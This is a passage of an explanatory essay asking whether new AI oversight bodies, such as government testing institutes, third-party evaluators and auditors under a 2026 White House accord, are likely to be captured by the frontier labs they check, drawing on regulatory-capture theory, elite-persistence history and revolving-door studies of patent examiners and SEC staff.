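# Do new AI oversight institutions get captured by the incumbents they were meant to check?

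## What capture means and how to recognise it

Regulatory capture happens when a body meant to oversee an industry on the public's behalf comes to serve the industry instead. Political scientists and economists developed the idea in the twentieth century, mostly by studying American agencies that oversaw railways, airlines, trucking and broadcasting. It is now relevant to artificial intelligence because governments, companies and non-profits are building bodies to test, audit and restrain the frontier labs, the companies that make the most capable general AI models. Many people who can do that work have worked for those labs, hold shares in them or depend on them for access.

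On 29 September 2026 six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed voluntary commitments with President Trump, known as the accord. In December they agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by the end of the year, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An external auditor is an outside firm that checks a company against a stated standard and reports the result. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that these auditors have no deadline for finishing. The White House announced no way of enforcing the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Each company will choose its own auditor, which raises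 the question of whom that auditor will answer to.

### Two older theories

The suspicion that regulators come to serve the companies they oversee goes back at least to 1892, when Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. The act had created the commission that supervised the railroads. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising almost nothing, and that with age it would lean further towards "the business and railroad view of things". As Carpenter and Moss (2014) point out in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, the letter records what one lawyer with a stake in the matter predicted, and doesn't show how the commission behaved. Scholars have nevertheless quoted it ever since as proof of capture.

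Olney's letter was a core piece of evidence for the political scientist Marver Bernstein's theory that agencies have a life cycle. In his *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), an agency begins in gestation, while public anger at an industry builds until the legislature acts. In its youth the agency is zealous but inexperienced, and the public that demanded it starts to lose interest. In maturity it settles into a routine, and its staff want to avoid quarrels with the firms they deal with every day. In old age it is passive and mostly protects the industry as it stands, which can happen without bribery.

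Weingast (1978) tested the life-cycle theory against the budgets Congress gave to agencies and tentatively rejected it. In Weingast's own model, an agency's behaviour depends on votes. Producers come to dominate the agency when its issue stops deciding elections, but a captured agency can recover if voters take the issue up again. Under either theory, the AI oversight bodies should be at their most vigorous now, because they are young and public attention is high. A good early record would therefore be weak evidence of how they will behave in ten years.

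The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation usually serves the industry from the start, rather than declining into doing so. Industries usually want regulation, and "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry", which benefits most from its design and operation. An industry can profit from the state's power to coerce through subsidies, barriers against new rivals, limits on substitute products (butter producers would like to suppress margarine) and price-fixing. Industries seldom prefer cash. US oil import quotas, for example, cost consumers about $5 billion a year. A cash subsidy of $2.5 billion would have been worth as much to the industry, but refiners would have had to share it with every newcomer to refining.

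In Stigler's account, voters put up with the quotas because each of them loses little, and learning about the quotas and organising against them would take more effort than the savings are worth. The industry has a great deal at stake, and if a legislator refuses its demands, it will work to elect someone who will agree to them.

Stigler's evidence was thin. One test used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States where railways ran longer hauls, and so were less threatened by trucks, allowed heavier ones, which suggests that the railways influenced the limits. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, argue that thinly populated states would have both longer hauls and less danger from heavy trucks, so a legislature that cared only about safety might have set the same limits. They also note that the US deregulated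 airlines and trucking within about a decade of Stigler's article, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that those industries had obtained regulation for their own protection.

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that statutes written specially for AI will let incumbents, the large technology companies that already lead when the rules arrive, shape those rules and entrench themselves. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports the opposite fear. In its 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics, think-tank researchers and others, most of the experts worried that industry would get weak regulation or none. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture, and think it has been the more common kind for decades. Evidence for Dickinson's concern would be rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow, while evidence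 of corrosive capture would be audits that no company ever fails.

### A stricter test

Companies capture an oversight body when, by their own action or influence, they turn it lastingly away from the public interest and towards their own. That definition stays close to the one in Carpenter and Moss, who ask anyone alleging capture to do the following:

- say what the public interest required, definitely enough that someone could show the claim to be wrong;
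- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
- show that the industry acted, and meant to, and that its action plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

Showing capture requires proof of deliberate and effective action by the industry. Evidence that firms benefited is not enough, since they can gain from a rule by accident or because the rule is good for everyone. Few cases meet this standard. The strongest American candidate is probably the Civil Aeronautics Board, which by Stigler's account had not allowed any new trunk airline to start up since 1938, but even there Carpenter and Moss find such proof elusive.

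Some famous claims of capture turn out to have little evidence behind them. In 1927 the US radio regulator declined to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, and later writers blamed incumbent stations that wanted no competitors. Moss and Carpenter, in the same volume's *Conclusion*, report that historical work found essentially no evidence for this. Listeners and radio manufacturers had also wanted the decision. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó, reviewing the field in 2006, judged that evidence on the causes and consequences of capture was scarce, and Moss and Carpenter thought this was still broadly true when they wrote.

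The test is difficult to apply to AI because the public interest is hard to define. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests using the intent of the statute as the benchmark. Several AI oversight bodies were not created by statute, so the nearest substitute is the mandate or commitment that launched them. This is a usable starting point, but it is suspect where the companies helped write the text.

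The demand for proof of intent is harder to defend. Carpenter and Moss concede that it may cause people to miss real cases, but they accept that risk because they think false accusations are far more common. Wei and colleagues require only that industry influence led to an outcome against the public interest. Their looser standard suits new institutions better, since documents that would prove intent seldom surface early. It still requires showing that the influence caused the outcome, which most casual accusations don't do.

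Capture also comes in degrees, and Moss and Carpenter put this into a simple inequality. Let *B* be the benefits of a regulation, *K* its costs, *C* the loss due to capture, and *η* the least net benefit that makes the regulation worth having. Capture is strong when

*B* − *K* − *C* < *η*

and weak when *C* is too small to push the total below that line. Suppose a testing regime brings benefits of 100 at a cost of 40, and *η* is zero. Influence that destroys 30 leaves the public better off with the regime than without it. Influence that destroys 70 doesn't. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare, which would make repair a better response than abolition in most cases.

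The comparison there is with no regulation at all. Olney's letter suggests that this can be too generous, because he valued the commission partly as protection against harsher laws. If a soft audit regime persuades legislators that they needn't act, *C* should include the value of the law they would otherwise have passed, though nobody knows how to measure that well.

### Former industry staff and cultural capture

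Much of the suspicion about AI oversight starts from people's career histories. The movement of staff between an oversight body and the firms it oversees, in either direction, is called the revolving door, and it gives people a motive to favour those firms. Carpenter and Moss compare it to a son's quarrel with his father days before the father is murdered, which is reason to investigate the son but not enough to convict him. Someone who has left a lab for a testing institute may still have friends and shares in the lab, but may also know exactly where its tests are weakest. To show capture, a critic has to find something the institute did differently, such as dropping a test or softening a finding, and show that the person's tie to the lab explains it. Economists have tried to do this statistically for other industries by following people as they change jobs.

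Cultural capture is harder to recognise. Overseers come to share the industry's view of the world without any bargain, by adopting the views of people they identify with, look up to or see often. The legal scholar James Kwak, who set out the idea in the Carpenter and Moss volume, describes regulators who sincerely believe that they serve the public best by advancing the industry's agenda. Interviewees raised status as a channel of capture in seven of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews.

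Carpenter and Moss hold cultural capture to the same standard as any other kind, so a shift in outlook counts only if it harms the public and firms deliberately worked to produce it. This seems too strict for AI. Testers and lab researchers may have studied together and read the same papers long before anyone set up an institute, and skipping a test because of a shared assumption does the same damage whether or not a company planned it. A shared outlook can also be correct, so the evidence for capture has to come from whose estimates the overseers accepted without checking and which questions they never asked.

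### What looks like capture and isn't

An oversight body with six staff and no right to demand documents will miss things even if no company has tried to influence it. More money and legal powers will fix that weakness but not capture, because a captured body with a bigger budget can do more for the industry. Weakness and capture overlap when companies have lobbied to keep the body small.

Political control is a separate problem, in which elected or appointed officials steer a body's staff, findings or publications. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, many people called the Minerals Management Service, the US offshore drilling regulator, a textbook case of capture. Christopher Carrigan's study, which Moss and Carpenter summarise, found that industry did press on the agency, but that voters and legislators had also pushed it towards industry by giving it possibly incompatible aims.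 Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found that political appointees at the US mine safety agency measurably changed enforcement, beyond any influence from the industry. If an AI institute stops publishing because a minister dislikes the results, the labs may welcome it, but the minister is responsible, and rules against taking gifts or jobs from industry would not prevent it.

Regulators also use industry expertise in the ordinary course of their work. Nolan McCarty's model, also in that volume, shows that regulators of a complicated activity may favour industry while honestly pursuing the public interest, because they need information that only firms have. The result can still be better for the public than a ban or no regulation. Bernstein made a similar point about new technologies in a later article, *The Regulatory Process*. When a technology is untested and changing fast, it is hard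 to separate regulating an industry from promoting it, and regulator and firm easily come to see their interests as the same, since no firm wants to build an unsafe nuclear reactor. AI fits that description closely. Reliance on a lab's information becomes worrying when the overseer has no way to check it.

Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think US AI policy was captured, though many disliked how much influence industry had. The interviews took place in January and February 2024, well before the accord.

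### Who oversees the labs, and what to ask

Several kinds of body now oversee AI. The American and British governments run institutes that test models. The European Union has a regulator, the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. Third-party evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, test models or examine safety practices, often with access that the labs grant them. The six companies have also promised to hire auditors.

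Stigler thought it was useless to scold the railroad commissioners for favouring railroads. He thought the way to get a different commission was to change its political support and reward its members for something other than serving the carriers. This advice about design applies as much to a private evaluator as to a federal agency. Five questions about an overseer's design help identify where a company could gain influence over it. The answers show how exposed the overseer is to capture, but showing that capture has happened also requires evidence that a decision changed and of what changed it.

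1. Who appoints and staffs the body? A company that picks its own overseer can pick an agreeable one. Where the staff expect to work next matters as much as where they came from.
2. Who pays? An auditor that needs the client's next contract has a reason to keep the client happy, even if everyone involved is honest.
3. Who writes the standard? A scrupulous audit against an easy standard produces a clean report.
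4. Who controls access to information? If the lab decides which model the testers see, and for how long, it can shape the result without touching the testers.
5. What can the body do about a fault, and what adverse findings has it published? An adverse finding is a published result that the organisation under examination would rather not see. Some bodies can fine a company or stop a product, and others can only write to it. The published record deserves the most weight, because any body can declare itself independent and only some have embarrassed the companies they depend on. An empty record is harder to read: the companies may have done nothing wrong, or the body may have been too weak to find it, or too close to them to say so.

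## How old elites kept power after a change of regime

When an AI oversight body starts out, the companies it will check have most of the staff and information it needs. Historians and economists have studied a similar problem on a larger scale. After a dictatorship or dynasty falls and new rules come in, some of the people who ran the old order soon help run the new one. This tendency of people or families at the top under one regime to be at the top under the next is called elite persistence.

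Explanations of how old elites kept power after a change of regime usually distinguish de jure from de facto power. De jure power comes from formal rules, such as votes or legal authority. De facto power comes from money, organisation, expertise or connections, regardless of the formal rules. A reform can transfer de jure power overnight while the same people keep de facto power.

### A model in which the elite buys its power back

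In *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2008) model an old elite that responds to losing de jure power by investing more in de facto power. Citizens far outnumber the elite, and in each period society is either a democracy or a nondemocracy. The elite wants economic institutions that hold wages down, as landowners might, and the citizens want a competitive labour market. Whichever side has more total power in a period chooses the economic institutions for that period and the political regime for the next.

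The elite gets its power by spending. Member *i* spends an amount *θ*ⁱ on lobbying, bribery, capturing parties or hiring armed men, and the elite's total power is

*P*ᴱ = *φ*ᴱ × (sum of all the *θ*ⁱ)

where *φ*ᴱ is the amount of power that one unit of spending buys. Citizens could spend too, but in equilibrium they don't, because each of them has so little to gain. (Stigler's voters put up with oil quotas for much the same reason.) The citizens' power is therefore

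*P*ᶜ = *ω* in a nondemocracy, and *P*ᶜ = *ω* + *η* in a democracy.

Here *ω* is a random number that changes every period, since nobody can predict how well a large crowd will organise. The fixed amount *η* is the de jure power that democracy gives the citizens, and is unrelated to the *η* in Moss and Carpenter's inequality.

Suppose every member of the elite spends the same amount, *θ*(*N*) or *θ*(*D*) depending on the regime. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that *ω* falls below *x*, the elite's odds of control are

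*p*(*N*) = *F*[*φ*ᴱ*Mθ*(*N*)] and *p*(*D*) = *F*[*φ*ᴱ*Mθ*(*D*) − *η*].

Each member keeps spending until the last unit only just pays for itself:

*φ*ᴱ × *f* × (Δ*R* + *β*Δ*V*ᴱ) = 1.

The density *f* measures how much one more unit of power improves the odds. Δ*R* is what a member gains this period if the elite is in control. *β*Δ*V*ᴱ is the discounted value of starting the next period in a nondemocracy rather than a democracy. A unit of spending costs 1 under either regime, and the prize in brackets is also the same under either regime. If *φ*ᴱ is the same as well, then *f* has to be equal in the two cases, and under the model's assumptions about the shape of *F* that makes the odds equal too. So

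*θ*(*D*) = *θ*(*N*) + *η*/(*φ*ᴱ*M*) and *p*(*D*) = *p*(*N*).

Acemoglu and Robinson use the term "invariance" for cases where the political regime changes back and forth but the chance of getting the elite's preferred economic institutions stays the same.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the elite has ten members, one unit of spending buys one unit of power, and control is worth 100 to each member. In a nondemocracy each member spends 3, which gives the elite a total power of 30. If *ω* falls below 30 in 70% of periods, the elite is in control 70% of the time. At that point, one more unit of power would raise the chance of control by one percentage point, which is worth 1 to the member who pays for it and costs 1, so nobody spends more.

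Democracy then gives the citizens an advantage of *η* = 20. If the elite kept spending 30, it would win only when *ω* fell below 10, which might happen 40% of the time. But another unit of spending is now worth more than it costs, so each member raises spending from 3 to 5. The elite's power rises to 50, or 30 after subtracting the citizens' advantage, and its chance of winning returns to 70%. The reform's only lasting effect is that the elite wastes another 20 units every period.

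### What breaks the result

Full invariance depends on some convenient assumptions, such as costs that rise linearly with spending. When Acemoglu and Robinson relax them, the elite usually recovers only part of its lost power.

The most useful change would be to make spending buy less power in a democracy than it did before. Suppose new rules against bribery and intimidation cut *φ*ᴱ in the example from 1 to 0.8. To get back to a 70% chance of control, each member of the elite would now have to spend 6.25, and the last unit would add only 0.8 of a percentage point to that chance. If control is still worth about 100, that unit costs more than it brings in, so they stop earlier and the citizens keep some of what they gained. Shrinking Δ*R*, the profit from being in control, also discourages spending.

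Giving the citizens more formal power (raising *η*) is less reliable. A moderate increase can raise the elite's odds of control, because it makes democracy worse for the elite and gives them more reason to avoid it. Democracy can become permanent only when *η* is so large that an elite spending nothing would always lose, and even then the outcome may depend on what everyone expects.

In a further version of the model, the elite needs more power to overthrow a democracy than to get its way on economic policy. Democracy can then last a long time while the elite gets its preferred policies even more often than it did under the old regime, because its members are also spending in the hope of ending democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson call this captured democracy. This version is probably the closest to the worry about AI oversight, which is more that the new bodies will survive and change nothing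 than that someone will abolish them.

The article's historical cases illustrate this theory but don't test it. After the American Civil War, slavery ended and Black men gained the vote, but Southern landowners still had many ways to control politics, and low-wage plantation farming continued. England's Glorious Revolution of 1688 strengthened Parliament and abolished trading monopolies, so the old elite lost both formal power and some of the income worth fighting for. Acemoglu and Robinson also don't specify exactly how an elite turns its resources into influence, which later researchers have examined more closely.

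### France after Vichy

In July 1940 the French parliament voted to give full powers to Marshal Pétain, whose Vichy government went on to collaborate with Nazi Germany. Of the 669 members who took part, 569 voted in favour. In April 1944, before France was liberated, the provisional government barred those 569 from politics unless they could prove they had been active in the resistance.

A local committee set up by the resistance judged each case first, and a three-man Jury d'honneur in Paris then confirmed or overruled its verdict. All three jurors had a legal background, and the chairman, René Cassin, was a law professor in Paris. Law graduates were a powerful network in French politics, where lawyers had made up 13 of the 19 heads of government between 1920 and 1940.

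In *The Origins of Elite Persistence*, Aidt, Lacroix and Méon (2022) compared the two verdicts on each of 399 defendants. The working paper became a journal article in 2026.

| Share of defendants cleared | Law graduates | Others | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local committees | 8.2% | 10.7% | −2.5 |
| Jury in Paris | 30.9% | 22.8% | +8.1 |

The gap between law graduates and others was 10.6 points more favourable to law graduates before the Jury than before the local committees. Better resistance records alone don't explain this difference, because the committees should have favoured law graduates for them too. The difference stays at roughly 10 points when the economists control for age, political posts and the evidence of resistance or collaboration in each file.

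To find out why, Aidt and colleagues catalogued 17,589 documents from the defendants' files. One defendant had complained to General de Gaulle: "It is not about justice, but about connections". The files partly support him. Law graduates wrote to the Jury about as often as other defendants did, and those direct contacts don't explain the advantage. Letters from law graduates' supporters seem to have mattered more. Law graduates had on average 1.23 supporters writing from Paris, against 0.70 for the others, and their supporters' letters came from organisations that corresponded more with the Jury. The law graduates' advantage is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for letters from Paris, or for how well connected the senders' organisations were, but it remains significant with some of the other measures of connections the economists tried.

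Their explanation is that a court discounts what a defendant says, because every defendant wants to be cleared, and may also discount a friend who would say anything to help. But it will listen to someone it knows who also cares about getting the verdict right. In their model, the letters that the court believes are true, so the jurors may not have cleared anyone who was guilty. The unfairness could have been to defendants who had equally good excuses but nobody in Paris to vouch for them. An AI evaluator could be unfair in the same way, without anyone acting in bad faith, if it accepted one company's explanation of a bad test result but dismissed an equally good one from another company.

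Defendants whom the Jury cleared were about 23 percentage points more likely to sit in parliament after the war than those it barred, even allowing for the committees' verdicts. Few defendants benefited from connections, though. Aidt and colleagues estimate that this advantage may have saved at least 11 law graduates, and the purge still left 299 of the 399 defendants barred.

### Ministers and families who came back

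The French case concerns people trying to escape a ban, but in many other countries the new government has invited members of the old elite into office. In *Autocratic Revolving Doors*, Olar used data for 1966 to 2020 to follow nearly 13,000 people who had served in the cabinets of autocracies that later became democracies. Fewer than 8% of them returned to a senior cabinet post under democracy, but at least one returned in 68 of 72 former autocracies. New democracies took an average of about ten and a half years to have a cabinet without anyone from the old cabinets.

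According to Olar, new leaders bring back ministers from the old regime because they know how to run a ministry and because their appointment reassures the old elite, which could otherwise derail the new regime. Jarbas Passarinho and João Paulo Velloso each spent eight years in the cabinet of Brazil's military dictatorship, but only Passarinho had belonged to its inner core. Passarinho became justice minister in 1990, under a president who needed the old elite's support in Congress, while Velloso never returned to the cabinet.

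The statistics follow the same pattern. Members of the autocracy's core group were more likely to return, and so were people who had held a major portfolio such as finance, defence or foreign affairs. People who had spent longer in an autocratic cabinet were less likely to return. Experience alone doesn't easily explain this, since the longest-serving ministers had the most of it. Perhaps long service also tied them too closely to the old regime. These are correlations, so they can't cleanly distinguish a leader who wants a competent minister from one who is buying off a rival.

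Some elites lost their position when a regime fell, then regained it by qualifying for positions under the new one. *People versus Places* (Shiue and Keller, 2025) uses family genealogies from Central China to follow married couples and their descendants across the fall of the Ming dynasty in 1644. Elite families lost influence immediately, but their descendants recovered and strengthened it under the Qing dynasty that followed. The regions that had suffered the most destruction stayed worse off. The families seem to have recovered by steering their sons towards the civil service examinations, and those that had been through more destruction passed this habit on more strongly.

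This route is harder to object to than the French one, because an examination is open and has a published standard, and a family that prepares its children for it isn't cheating. Old elites can still do well if they are better placed than anyone else to prepare. For the same reason, an AI testing institute that hired strictly on technical merit might end up recruiting mainly from the labs.

### Where old elites lost ground

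These studies look at elites that survived, so they could easily give the impression that elites always do. The Chilean Congress is a useful check on that impression. In *Elitism in the Aisle*, Bro and Luna (2026) listed 298 surnames that belong to Chile's upper class today and also appear in historical records of the elite, such as registers of colonial nobility or large landowners. They counted how many members of Congress had those names between 1834 and 2020.

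The share peaked at about 52% in the 1860s and had fallen to about 12% by the 2010s. Bro and Luna estimate a sudden drop of 13.3 percentage points around 1925, when Chile adopted a new constitution, although the data fit a break a few years earlier almost as well. The constitution introduced a salary for members of Congress, which may have let people without private wealth take a seat. But it also strengthened the presidency and separated church and state, and the middle classes were entering politics anyway at the time, so nobody can say how much the salary contributed.

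The old families, whose surnames belong to about 2% of the population, still have around seven times their proportional share of seats. The decline in their share also overstates how far Congress opened up, because some of the lost seats went to newer rich families whose names aren't on the list. Even so, what Congress talked about changed along with its membership. In speeches from 1910 to 1950, legislators with common surnames gave more attention to labour and industry than those with elite surnames did, even within the same party, and the gap widened over time. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that who sits in an institution affects what it does.

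The American South offers a more direct test of exclusion. In 1865 President Andrew Johnson offered amnesty to most former Confederates but excluded, among others, anyone with taxable property above $20,000. People in that group could not vote or hold office for nearly three years unless they obtained a pardon. *Amnesty Policy and Elite Persistence in the Postbellum South* (Poulos, 2021) compared people just above the threshold with people just below it, who should have been alike in most other respects.

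Delegates to the Reconstruction conventions, which rewrote the Southern states' constitutions, were much less likely to hold office afterwards if they were just above the cutoff for exclusion from politics than if they were just below it. Exclusion therefore had a lasting effect on political careers, but Poulos found no evidence that it affected later wealth, either among the delegates or in a larger sample of slaveholders.

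That null result can show only that a temporary and avoidable loss of political rights did not measurably reduce the wealth of people close to the $20,000 line. The penalty was mild, since Johnson approved virtually every application for a pardon, some 13,500 of them by late 1867. The result doesn't show that planters kept their fortunes through the war, because emancipation hit people on both sides of the line, and it is little evidence about the very rich, whose wealth was far above $20,000. It fits Acemoglu and Robinson's picture, in which an elite can lose formal power and keep the means to buy influence, but it doesn't show that anyone used the money that way.

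The South also shows that an elite's policies can outlast its members' time in power. Poulos cites a study of South Carolina which found that almost two-thirds of legislators were planters or farmers in 1850 and 1860, and that two-thirds were lawyers after the war. Yet repressive tenant farming replaced slavery, and the economy went on favouring landowners. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that their model doesn't cover cases like this, where a new elite continues the old one's policies. Counting how many of an oversight body's staff used to work at a lab can therefore mislead in either direction, since a body with no former lab employees could still do what the labs want.

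### How far the comparison with AI holds

Expertise is scarce in AI oversight, as it was in the new democracies, and connections between evaluators and labs probably matter too. The labs are also rich and few in number. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a smaller elite is better at organising because each member gets more of the benefit from its own spending, although that result depends on the model's assumptions.

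The biggest difference is that nobody has deposed the labs. Vichy's deputies had lost their right to hold office and needed someone to restore it. The labs still decide what to build and mostly decide when to release it, while governments and non-profits set up oversight bodies beside them. In the model's terms, many of these bodies have an *η* close to zero. The White House accord is an obvious example, since it has no announced means of enforcement and the companies choose their own auditors. The labs have little reason to spend money resisting a body like that, so a lack of lobbying around it wouldn't be a good sign.

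This also changes what it means for a former lab employee to join an oversight body. Passarinho was returning to power, whereas a researcher who leaves a lab for a government testing institute may well be taking a pay cut, and may be leaving because they disagreed with the lab. Their new job is not necessarily secure either. A former Anthropic researcher was dismissed as head of the US government's AI testing centre.

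These elites also had more time than AI companies have had. The Ming families had generations in which to recover, and French lawyers built their networks over whole careers, through law school, the bar and its clubs. People in AI change jobs every few years and the leading companies are young, so inherited loyalty is a weak explanation for anything an evaluator does, and the prospect of their next job might be a stronger one.

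The historical studies are better used as a source of predictions about AI oversight bodies, and some of those predictions are specific enough to check. The studies don't establish that these bodies will serve the labs.

If Acemoglu and Robinson's mechanism is at work, AI labs should spend more on lobbying and on hiring former officials soon after an oversight body gains the right to block a release or impose a fine. This spending should rise more around such bodies than around those that can only give advice. The labs' budgets are growing anyway, so a fair test would compare jurisdictions or bodies over the same period. If spending doesn't respond to powers at all, the model is a poor guide to AI.

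The model also predicts that extra powers alone may not change an oversight body's results. The number of adverse findings, delayed releases or required fixes might stay much the same unless the body also gets rules that make influence harder to buy, such as limits on gifts and on jobs with the companies it oversees, which correspond to a lower *φ*ᴱ in the model.

The French study suggests a way to test whether connections influence AI evaluations. Two evaluators with different ties to the industry would examine the same models. If labs with close links to one evaluator did better there than with the other, connections would be a likely reason. Both evaluators would have to publish their results, and researchers would need many cases. Aidt and colleagues had two verdicts on each of 399 defendants, and even then the statistical evidence for a gap of about 10 points was only moderate. There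 are far fewer frontier models, so for some years such a test would detect only very large favours.

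## What happens when regulators and firms exchange staff

Companies often hire the people who used to regulate them. Emery and Faccio found in *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* that more than half of 12,869 firms had someone in a top position who had once worked for a US executive-branch agency. Economists disagree about how the prospect of such a job affects officials while they are still in government.

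An official who hopes to work for a firm may go easy on it. Economists call this the quid pro quo or rent-seeking hypothesis. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) point out in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* that a bribe requires an explicit agreement, which a whistleblower can expose. The prospect of a job can influence an official without such an agreement, because officials can see whom the industry has hired before.

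The same ambition could also make an official tougher. According to the human capital hypothesis, firms hire former regulators for their skill, so a record of finding violations improves an official's job prospects. In a variant called regulatory schooling, officials favour complicated rules because expertise in them will be worth more to a future employer. The harm to the public then comes from needless complexity rather than lax regulation.

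People who move from industry into government may be lenient out of loyalty or habit, or their inside knowledge may make them better at finding faults.

These ideas are hard to test because people aren't assigned to jobs at random. An official who approved a firm's applications and then joined it may have admired its work. Or the firm may have picked someone who already shared its views. Able people also probably do better work and get more job offers.

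### Officials who favour a future employer

The clearest evidence of leniency comes from the US patent office. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) linked just over a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and the law firms that filed them, then traced which examiners later joined which firms. Examiners have great discretion, and their supervisors mostly rubber-stamp their decisions. Examiners also know which law firm filed each application because its name is on the cover sheet. After two years, an examiner earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a patent attorney can start at up to $160,000.

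In a simplified version of Tabakovic and Wollmann's model, an examiner's generosity towards a firm is

*y* = *θx* + *m*

where *x* is how much the examiner wants to work there and *m* is how much patent protection the examiner thinks the firm deserves. Capture means that *θ* is above zero. The difficulty is that *x* and *m* may rise together, since an examiner who happens to see excellent applications from a firm may approve them and also want to join it.

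An application was 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points more likely to succeed if the firm that filed it later hired the examiner. The lower figure comes from comparing each examiner's decisions across firms and each firm's results across examiners, so it doesn't just reflect generous examiners or firms with strong applications. The office assigns applications roughly at random within narrow technical groups, which makes it hard for examiners to pick easy cases from a favourite firm.

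Examiners were also lenient towards firms that might have hired them but didn't. Law firms in the same ZIP code as an examiner's eventual employer had an advantage of about 5 points. The advantage for actual future employers averaged 16 points in years of strong job growth and 7.4 points in weak years, when firms were hiring fewer examiners.

Examiners who later left for law firms granted more patents to firms near their old universities, where they tended to find jobs. Examiners who stayed at the patent office showed no such pattern. All the examiners had chosen their universities before they saw any applications, so admiration for a firm's work can't explain this result.

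Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21 to 27% fewer citations from later patents, a rough sign of lower quality. But the other patents these examiners granted received about 6 to 9% more citations than those granted by their colleagues. These examiners may have been better than average at their job except when a possible employer was involved.

This is good evidence for the quid pro quo hypothesis, although Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that it doesn't imply explicit deals. But it doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, because nothing in the data shows that the law firms set out to influence anyone.

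Credit-rating analysts, who judge how likely companies are to repay their debts, show a similar pattern. From 2006 to about 2011, 129 of them left the three main agencies for companies they had helped rate, according to a Wall Street Journal count cited in The New Republic's *Why Credit Rating Agencies Go Easy*. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared analysts' ratings with those from other agencies and found that analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before changing jobs. They didn't do the same for the other firms they rated, so general optimism isn't the explanation. The effect was modest; Tabakovic and Wollmann put it at roughly a tenth of a standard deviation in the ratings.

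Analysts who left for investment banks were more accurate than their peers, according to ProMarket's account of Kempf's *The Job Rating Game* (2019). Kempf also found that they favoured their future employers by about as much as Cornaggia and colleagues had found. An agency that judged these analysts by their average accuracy would therefore have missed the favouritism.

### Jobs where toughness pays

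Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, seem to behave differently. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (2014), deHaan, Koh and colleagues followed 336 SEC trial lawyers through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. About 31% of the lawyers later joined private law firms. If they had been trying to please those firms, their cases should have ended more leniently.

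SEC lawyers who later joined firms that specialised in defending clients against the SEC had been tougher while at the agency. Damages in their cases were 28% higher when the firm they later joined was at the 75th percentile of specialisation rather than the median. Criminal proceedings and charges against the chief executive were also somewhat more likely.

This supports the human capital hypothesis, but able lawyers might both win more and get better job offers. The result held when deHaan and colleagues adjusted for education, experience and how likely each lawyer was to leave. They couldn't observe the cases the SEC never brought, where a favour would be easiest to hide. On some measures, enforcement was weaker among lawyers who worked in Washington or later joined firms with many SEC alumni, where contacts may have mattered more. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, judged the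 research on SEC staff inconclusive.

Employers' different incentives could explain the contrast with patents. A law firm that files patent applications benefits directly from a lenient examiner. A defence firm loses little when an SEC lawyer is hard on another firm's client, and it may later want to hire that lawyer.

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, reached a similar conclusion about bank regulators, using some 34,000 CVs from a professional networking site. More regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was severe, and more people joined the regulators as well. If banks rewarded leniency, fewer regulators should have left at those times. Lucca and colleagues think the pattern fits regulatory schooling better than rewards for leniency.

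Their evidence is much weaker than the patent evidence, as they acknowledge. They compared states and years, not individual decisions, so they can't tell whether the people who left were the strict ones. A bank in trouble with its regulator might want to hire someone who still has friends there.

### People who come from industry

deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and those who hadn't, though that sample was small. A larger study of SEC accountants did find one. Kubic, Toynbee and Silva (2024), in *Conflicted Regulators*, examined over 19,000 reviews of companies' financial statements by more than 250 accountants. Most of these accountants had worked for one of the Big Four accounting firms, which audit most public companies and also supply many of the US audit regulator's staff. They therefore often reviewed accounts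 that their old firm had approved.

To measure missed errors, the researchers looked at statements that companies later had to correct, so each contained an error. Teams without a connection to the auditor caught the error 32% of the time, and teams with a connected reviewer caught it 16 to 19% of the time, according to McCombs School of Business' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*, which describes the version published in 2026. The 2024 working paper reported a smaller reduction of about 30%.

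SEC reviewers who had worked for a company's auditor asked the company fewer questions and pushed back less on its answers. The effect was strongest in their first three to five years at the SEC and then began to fade. Shared training is a more natural explanation than the hope of returning to their old firm, which some may have had but which has no obvious reason to fade in this way. Someone who learned to audit at a firm may still find its methods reasonable after leaving. A former AI lab employee who reviews that lab's safety tests could have the same blind spot.

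### What cooling-off periods achieve and cost

US federal law mostly limits what former officials may do in a new job rather than which job they may take. A senior official can join a regulated company immediately and advise colleagues there behind the scenes, but may not contact the old agency on the company's behalf for a year.

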